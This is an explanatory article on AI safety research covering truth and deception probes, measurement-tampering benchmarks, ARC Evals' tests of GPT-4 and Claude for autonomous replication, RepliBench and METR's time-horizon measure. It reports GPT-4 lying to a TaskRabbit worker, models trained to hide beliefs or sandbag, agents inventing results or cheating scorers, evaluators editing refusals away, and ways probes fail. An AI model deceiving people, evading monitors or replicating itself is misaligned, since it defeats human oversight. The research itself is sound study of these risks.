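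Another method looked for unusual activity instead of the right answer. The researchers recorded the probes' readings at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far readings on other prompts departed from that pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It worked less well on subjects where changing the name from Alice to Bob had little effect on the model's answers, which suggests that it detected more than the change of name.

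### Redwood's tampering benchmark

A few months earlier, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) had turned ARC's vault into a Python program. The vault is a list containing a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" each run a few lines of code, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include a diamond. In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a remaining rock passes the hardness check and the protector's code has made the other two checks always report success.

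Redwood called a case a real positive if the measurements were positive and the diamond was still in the vault, and a fake positive if the measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. Each dataset had a trusted part, where the measurements were always right, and an untrusted part, where they could be wrong and the detection methods did not receive the correct answers. A method's score was the probability that it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one. Redwood compared these scores with a ceiling, the score of a model trained on the correct answers.

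| What the detector must establish | Measurements | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | Four methods clearly beat simple baselines |
| Whether an AI system in a story will meet its profit target | Three checks by an auditor, with results predicted by GPT-4 | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Three methods beat the baselines but stayed far from the ceiling |
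| Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three properties of a rewritten version | MPT, 7 billion | Two methods beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Whether a computer program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | CodeGen, 2 billion | The simple baselines beat the new methods |

One of the better methods used cases where the measurements disagreed. If the contents of the vault seem hard enough but not shiny enough, something like partial tampering may have occurred. A probe that recognises these cases might also recognise complete tampering. Another method trained a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives would look stranger than real ones. A third method removed the direction in the activations that indicated whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on what was left.

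The size of the remaining gap on the diamond dataset is unclear, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that four methods came close to the ceiling and in another that none did. Program correctness, the most realistic of the four problems, gave the worst results. A detector can't recover knowledge that the model lacks, and they attributed the poor results mainly to the models, which struggled even to predict the test results.

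### What else a probe might detect

A probe can score well without detecting truth. It might detect what the model is about to say, what a person would believe, or something correlated with truth in its training data, such as the absence of the word "not".

EleutherAI's design is best at ruling out probes that track what the model is about to say. Bob's prompts make the model's answer differ from the correct one, so a probe that tracked the model's answer would do badly. Bob's mistakes also follow their own rules, so a probe could not succeed by reversing every answer. However, the model's answer and Bob's mistaken belief are the same in these prompts, so the experiment could not test a model that represents a person's belief separately from its own answer. Fine-tuning on Alice's prompts may also have made the correct answers easier for a probe to read than in an ordinary model. Mallen and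 colleagues regarded that training as an advantage because it gave the models knowledge for the probes to find.

Redwood's design better separates the truth from what a person would believe. Someone who saw only the measurements would believe the same thing about real and fake positives, so a probe that tracked this belief could not tell them apart. A probe could still track something else that correlates with truth, and the method that looked for strangeness relied on such a correlate by design. Roger and colleagues warned that methods which worked on the diamond programs might be exploiting patterns absent from realistic tampering.

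*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines the ambiguity ARC identified, using a model that learned to deceive through rewards. If a probe trains only on examples where the model is truthful, "this statement is true" and "the model will say this" have identical labels, so no amount of such data can separate them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds statements that are neither true nor false to test whether probes detect truth or only something correlated with it. Probes trained to choose between true and false often classified these statements as one or the other with high confidence, which suggests they had learned something only partly related to truth.

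### Deception probes on larger models

In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, which has nearly six times as many parameters as the largest quirky model. They paired factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, trained a probe on the difference, and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary responses. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%, which is still far better than chance.

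Lies of this kind seem easier to detect in larger models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes were no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 70% to 80% accurate on models above 7 billion. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, told 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters to lie about facts they knew. All four of their detectors worked better on more capable models, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

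They then fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to keep secrets, for a total of 13 models. One kind believed the user was a woman and denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly at mathematics questions in English. The researchers kept examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief it was about to deny. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

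| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to hide something |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Chance is 0.5, so two of the detectors had become nearly useless at their chosen thresholds. Apollo's type of probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it had some ability to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. A language model that read the hidden reasoning scored 0.82, though the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected examples with revealing reasoning.

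Fine-tuning caused only part of the drop, since Apollo's type of probe also did poorly on a model merely instructed to hide the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 with instructions alone, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

Testing on hidden beliefs is circular, because researchers must establish what a model believes before they can call its answer a lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. One model trained to treat the user as female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers have too few examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds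 are not enough.

Simpler secrets are easier to verify and to extract. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders both recovered the word, but so did methods that used only the model's text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that their developers had censored, and finds that asking the same model to classify its own answer detects lies well. Probes took less compute and were faster. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team had to identify models that another had trained to underperform on purpose. Probes showed promise only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming, so this is weak evidence that probes would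 have found them during the game.

### When the kind of lie changes

Probes often fail when the test differs from their training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well among five kinds. However, they did not detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes generally do not transfer between tasks, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that superficial changes in wording make probes less accurate.

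In one benchmark, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. The benchmark's own probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it nearly always ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a high score on this benchmark can be just as misleading. Of the model's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking only whether a reply denied knowledge would give an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations.

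To remove this clue, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Directions derived from a model playing deceptive and honest characters then did no better on Llama than random directions. They built another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. When they set six detectors to flag only 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, no detector caught half of the lies on any model.

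Training a probe on more kinds of lie can help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. But this requires labelled examples of each kind, and in ARC's problem people cannot label the cases that matter most.

### Probes in production

Laboratories have had more success with probes that detect harmful requests from users. Google DeepMind's researchers had already found that simple probes did this better than sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic uses a probe as the first stage of its production filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes similar work that informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes in the paper performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because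 the monitored model already computes the activations they use.

Long prompts were a major obstacle. A simple probe averages its scores over all $n$ tokens, so a short harmful passage can disappear in a long document. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each score 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 30 tokens, the average is 3. In one of 10,000 tokens, it is −0.99, and the probe passes the prompt as harmless. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum:

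$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j \quad\longrightarrow\quad \max_{j}\; w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$. The maximum is 5 in both prompts. The actual probe first passes each activation through a small network, then adds up several such maxima. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

Combining a probe with a language model gave the lowest error. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. It did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

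*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) extends this approach but takes its training labels from a language model. It leaves open whether the probes would transfer to other deployed systems or work on a model that deliberately tries to evade them.

Detecting misuse is easier than ARC's problem because people can read a request and decide whether it is harmful. Developers can therefore collect examples, measure errors and retrain the probe when users change their behaviour. A probe that detects a correlate of harm is still useful if the correlate is reliable enough. Cooney and colleagues similarly consider it plausible that lie detectors could help auditors as one tool among many, but think current methods are far from supporting a claim such as "this model does not have a hidden goal" with 95% confidence.

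### ARC's theory programme

ARC approached its problem through the theory of explaining neural networks rather than through better probes. It hoped, in part, to detect when a model produces a good-looking result for an unusual reason, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. In the vault example, the footage normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and tampering produces the same footage in a different way. EleutherAI's detector did something similar with good results on quirky models, but ARC wants a method that works in the worst case. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher in 2026, nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly "on the back burner".

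The same researcher gives a reason to doubt that probing a finished model could ever meet ARC's standard. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, a probe might find nothing. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

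ARC now works mainly on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. A single neuron shows the idea. Suppose it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$ and the inputs $x$ are independent standard normal numbers. Then $w \cdot x$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\lVert w \rVert$, and the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)\big] = \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

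For $w = (3, 4)$, this gives 1.99. Averaging the outputs on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3. In deeper networks, ARC calculates the mean, variance and further statistics of each layer from those of the previous layer. It conjectures that for any architecture, when performance is averaged over random weights, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling. If such methods worked on trained models, developers could use them to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action that no test had produced, and could train the model to lower that probability.

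*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and experiments, that its method is substantially more efficient than sampling for wide, untrained networks with random weights. Jacob Hilton of ARC describes earlier experiments on small transformers in the talk *Low probability estimation*. In those experiments, methods that analysed the weights and activations beat simple sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that did not analyse them. ARC then moved to simpler networks. It does not yet have a full account of how to find and use the structure that training creates, even in a non-trivial toy problem.

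Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he describes the programme as a bet that everything a neural network does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and a bet that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

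## ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude as autonomous agents

While ARC's theorists worked on methods for future systems, its evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested the most capable models available at the time. The team wanted to know whether a language model connected to a computer could keep itself running without its developer's help.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

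- earn an income, whether from honest freelancing or from crime
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into extra computing power
- get copies of its weights and supporting programs running on other machines, and improve itself
- notice when an approach is not working and try a different one

The definition does not require a model to escape from its developer, because the team wanted a threshold that would still help limit risk if someone stole or leaked the weights.

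The team chose this threshold because a model's danger becomes much harder to estimate once the model crosses it. Copies could fine-tune themselves, train more capable successors, or earn money to pay for more copies. A tester would have to estimate what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years. Even fairly simple crimes, such as blackmail, could do great harm at that scale.

### Early access and the TaskRabbit worker

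OpenAI gave ARC a pre-release version of GPT-4 as part of its red-teaming, in which outside experts look for dangerous behaviour before a launch. ARC could prompt the model but could not fine-tune it, and did not get the final version before release. OpenAI disclosed both limits in the GPT-4 system card, the safety document it published in March 2023. It reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. It also acknowledged that the final version had improvements, such as a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), that were relevant to some of the weaknesses ARC had found.

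An anecdote in the same document became much better known than the result. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

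A researcher had suggested that GPT-4 use TaskRabbit. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands on the website and told it what happened. It wrote down its reasoning because the researchers had prompted it to think aloud. GPT-4 did come up with the excuse itself, but many news reports gave the impression that it had planned and carried out everything alone. The episode is good evidence that the model could invent a plausible lie to complete a task, but poor evidence that it could act autonomously. ARC Evals later wrote that the excerpt had received more attention than the team expected. The experiment was not part of the team's more systematic study, published later in 2023.

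### How the agents worked

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it to turn that text into actions. The researchers called this program scaffolding, and the model and scaffolding together an agent. Their agents worked in a loop:

1. The scaffolding sends the model a goal, a list of possible actions and a history of the run so far.
2. The model can write out its thoughts, and then chooses an action, such as running a command.
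3. The scaffolding carries out the action on a virtual machine, in many cases after a person has reviewed it.
4. The scaffolding adds the thoughts, the action and its result to the history, and the loop starts again.

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents in this way. The first combined the released GPT-4 with scaffolding that could only run commands and record thoughts. The second let the same model delegate subtasks to fresh copies of itself and to a web-browsing agent. The third and fourth used the same scaffolding as the second, but with the pre-release GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, respectively.

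The standing instructions for the simple GPT-4 agent gave it the ultimate goal of gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible. They also stated that the model had been fine-tuned to use the scaffolding, although ARC had no means of fine-tuning it.

Each agent attempted each of the 12 tasks once, for 48 runs in total. The easiest task was to search a computer's files for a password. The hardest were to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA-7B to handle longer texts and to get a particular student's university password through a phishing attack. The student had agreed to take part, and the agents were not allowed to email anyone outside the organisation.

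Human overseers watched the runs but generally did not help. They checked any action that would affect the outside world, and sometimes simulated its result. In the phishing task, for example, they would redirect the agent's emails to themselves and play the student. They also corrected faults in the researchers' own tools.

The overseers also overrode refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to refuse unethical requests, but the researchers wanted to know what the models could do, regardless of inclination. If a model wrote that it could not complete a task, the overseer changed the sentence to say that the model would make a plan to accomplish the task, then let it continue. This was usually enough to prevent further refusals. In one phishing run, the overseer made ten such changes, affecting about 6% of the agent's actions. From these runs, the researchers could get a rough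 idea of what someone might achieve with a model that had not been trained to refuse, but not how much more capable fine-tuning might make it.

When a run ended, a person scored it as complete, partially complete or not complete, using criteria written for that task. When asked for the ten most read BBC articles, an agent earned partial credit for any correct title from the BBC News homepage. In the phishing task, an unconvincing fake login page limited the run to partial credit, even if every other step succeeded.

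### What succeeded and what failed

| Task | Agents that completed it, of 4 | Partly completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a password in a computer's files | 4 | 0 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 | 0 |
| Look up an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 | 0 |
| List the ten most read BBC articles | 1 | 2 |
| Set up EleutherAI's GPT-J on a rented server | 0 | 1 |
| Seven others, including phishing and creating a Bitcoin wallet | 0 | 0 |

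Nine of the 48 runs succeeded and three earned partial credit. The successful runs were on short tasks that mostly involved finding information or using a documented service. The agents could write suitable code, navigate web pages and recover from some mistakes, especially when an error message showed the cause. On longer tasks, they often produced a plausible plan and carried out many of its steps, then failed to get past an obstacle.

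Many runs ended in a loop, with the agent repeating an action that had already failed. Such loops accounted for more than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks. Agents also made up results, such as the names and email addresses of a company's new employees. They misdiagnosed errors, for instance by attributing a problem in their code to invalid login details.

Agents made some mistakes because they poorly understood their own situation. They delegated subtasks without passing on the required passwords. The Claude agent had to make sure that its scaffolding would restart after a failure. It guessed the wrong location for the scaffolding, then ran a command to stop it as a test. If the scaffolding had been on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down.

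The most detailed example is a phishing run with more than a hundred actions. The agent researched a different person with the same name as the target, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and finally got stuck in a loop on a web-hosting company's site.

The released GPT-4 completed four tasks with the delegating scaffolding, three more than the pre-release version. The researchers suggested that OpenAI's fine-tuning had caused the improvement, although it was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless. The evidence for this is thin, because the released version could also take in about 32,000 tokens, compared with about 6,000 words for the earlier one. Each task was also run only once, so chance could explain the difference. If the two versions were equally capable, all three differences would favour the released one an eighth of the time. Still, the comparison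 was a reason to distrust safety tests on an unfinished version of a model.

### What the failures could rule out

Kinniment and colleagues chose 12 tasks that they thought were easier than surviving in the wild. An agent capable of autonomous replication and adaptation should therefore have completed most or all of them, so failing most of them was good evidence that an agent lacked that ability. But an agent could have passed all 12 and still been unable to sustain itself, particularly since the researchers had supplied some of the online accounts it would need.

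This reasoning applies to an agent, not to the model inside it. The main criticism of the study is that its elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, was weak. The researchers did not fine-tune the models, and they described their agents as what someone could build with moderate effort from public techniques. They also ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. This made runs easier to reproduce but may have encouraged the repetitive loops. The researchers acknowledged that the loops might be sensitive to small changes in temperature, fine-tuning or scaffolding, so some of the failures might have been easy to fix.

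ARC concluded only that casual users who could not fine-tune these versions of GPT-4 or Claude were highly unlikely to come close to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). ARC did not publish the agents' code. In 2023, Thomas Broadley, who later worked at METR, independently reproduced part of the study with an agent he built, which suggests that the findings did not depend on details of the original code.

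The researchers also warned that their tests could not give good assurance about the next generation of models (roughly a hundredfold increase in effective training compute), and that developers would have to run further tests during training. One problem was that all-or-nothing scores are a poor measure of how close an agent is to succeeding. An agent that completes nine of a task's ten steps may score the same as one that completes two, and a small improvement could turn many failures into successes at once. The researchers recommended looking for tasks on which performance improves continuously with scale, so that evaluators could extrapolate.

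### RepliBench

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute took a different approach to the same problem in *RepliBench*, whose first author was Sid Black, a founder of EleutherAI and Conjecture. The benchmark divides replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, covering how a model might obtain resources, get hold of its own weights, install itself on new computers and stay there. The separate tasks let testers see which obstacles remain.

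The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 families, and nine when only the hardest version of each counted. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a lenient standard. If attempts are independent, a model can meet it by succeeding on slightly more than 6.7% of them, because

$$1 - (1 - 0.067)^{10} \approx 0.5$$

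ARC Evals gave each agent one attempt per task. An agent in the real world might be able to try repeatedly, but some failures, such as triggering a fraud check, could prevent further attempts.

The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. They still struggled to pass cloud providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Success rates on separate steps also overstate how often an agent would complete the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance at each of five necessary steps, and no second attempts, completes all five about 3% of the time. In controlled tests in 2026, newer agents copied themselves onto other machines.

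The negative result from 2023 was therefore no longer a reliable guide to current models. It was probably right about GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with the scaffolding of the time. But it depended on agents failing at fairly basic steps, and within two years models could do most of those steps in isolation. ARC had warned that this could happen.

### From pass or fail to time horizons

One reader of ARC Evals' announcement suggested giving the same tasks to human programmers to see whether they could complete them all and how long they would take. ARC Evals, now called METR, later built its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, on a similar idea. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model has an even chance of completing.

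To estimate it, METR fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, the predicted probability that the agent succeeds is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic function of the logarithm of $t$, the S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes.

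Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks of each of three lengths. It completes 16 of the half-hour tasks, 10 of the two-hour tasks and 4 of the eight-hour tasks. The fitting program looks for the values of $h$ and $b$ that make these results most likely. Here $h = 2$ hours and $b = 1$ match them exactly:

$$P(0.5) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 80\%, \qquad P(2) = \frac{1}{1 + 1} = 50\%, \qquad P(8) = \frac{1}{1 + 4} = 20\%$$

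The agent's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. If a later model has the same $b$ and a 50% horizon $h$ of four hours, it should complete a third of the eight-hour tasks. The measure changes gradually as models improve, unlike a list of passes and failures.

To measure how long tasks take humans, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.

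A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as a limit on how long an agent can work. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to a project, and an employee who already knows the code could often do the same work faster.

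In its original paper, in March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new horizons generally fell within the earlier margins of error, but the doubling time for models released since 2023 was about 4.3 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

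### What the horizon can and cannot measure

The measure soon ran out of hard tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that the tests were nearly saturated and that she did not take the specific number literally. She had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were far too conservative. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate its horizon precisely.

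The estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose the agent in the earlier example also fails one in twenty one-minute tasks, perhaps because it misreads the instructions. With $h = 2$ hours and $b = 1$, the formula predicts failure on fewer than one in a hundred. Lowering $b$ to 0.6 raises that to about one in twenty, but it also cuts the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 12. A few careless errors on trivial tasks therefore make the agent look much less reliable on longer ones. METR (2026) found this problem in its own results, where reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

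Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several such errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting the people who failed at a task raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of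 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10% in these tests. It could change more if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the available data could not rule out.

*How to game the METR plot* makes a more basic objection, that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic formula. If the tasks in a test take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, each additional task a model can complete roughly doubles its horizon, so steady progress through the list looks exponential. This is a fair warning about the shape of the graph, but the formula cannot determine how many months pass before a model can complete the next task, which is the pace the doubling time measures.

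The tasks are probably a bigger limitation. They are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. In METR's original results, no model completed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the headline finding. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

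### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR replaced its task suite with one that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

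METR also added tasks that call for judgment, because automatic scoring has made it easier to train models on code and mathematics than on work such as choosing a research direction. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

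Results from real workplaces also lag behind the headline horizon. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its staff than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check. People disagree about how to interpret that gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's data with horizons extrapolated from models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times longer than the one inside OpenAI, and 41 times longer in a comparison using similar data from Google. These ratios overstate the case against METR's own measurements because Naam compared workplace data with extrapolations, and the work itself was different. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that models fell short in the workplace.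 None of the six models that attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard it sets for employees.

The gap may matter less for the original question about replication than for office work, because renting a server and installing software have clear tests of success. Earning money and recovering from setbacks are messier, so a long time horizon on software tasks is weaker evidence that a model could do them for months.

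### Closer access, with redactions

Testing for dangerous autonomy before release has spread beyond ARC's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. METR has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

METR also has more to examine than ARC did in 2023, when ARC saw little besides a model's outputs. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it could examine the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Deliberate underperformance would undermine any test of this type, and an evaluator who sees only a model's actions is unlikely to detect it. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything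 might make the results misleading.

METR has since begun to review companies' arguments that their models are safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, and Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of that case with METR. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion without other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

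Two sets of reviews in late 2026 show how much the terms of access matter. On October 20, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models were likely to cause catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They did not think the evidence was enough to confidently rule out misalignment.

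The reviews of November 5 drew on much closer access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

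Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted material. It also said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In 2023 ARC Evals published full transcripts of its agents' runs, so anyone could look for mistakes in the scoring. The 2026 reviews address more important questions with better evidence, but outsiders must rely much more on METR's judgment.
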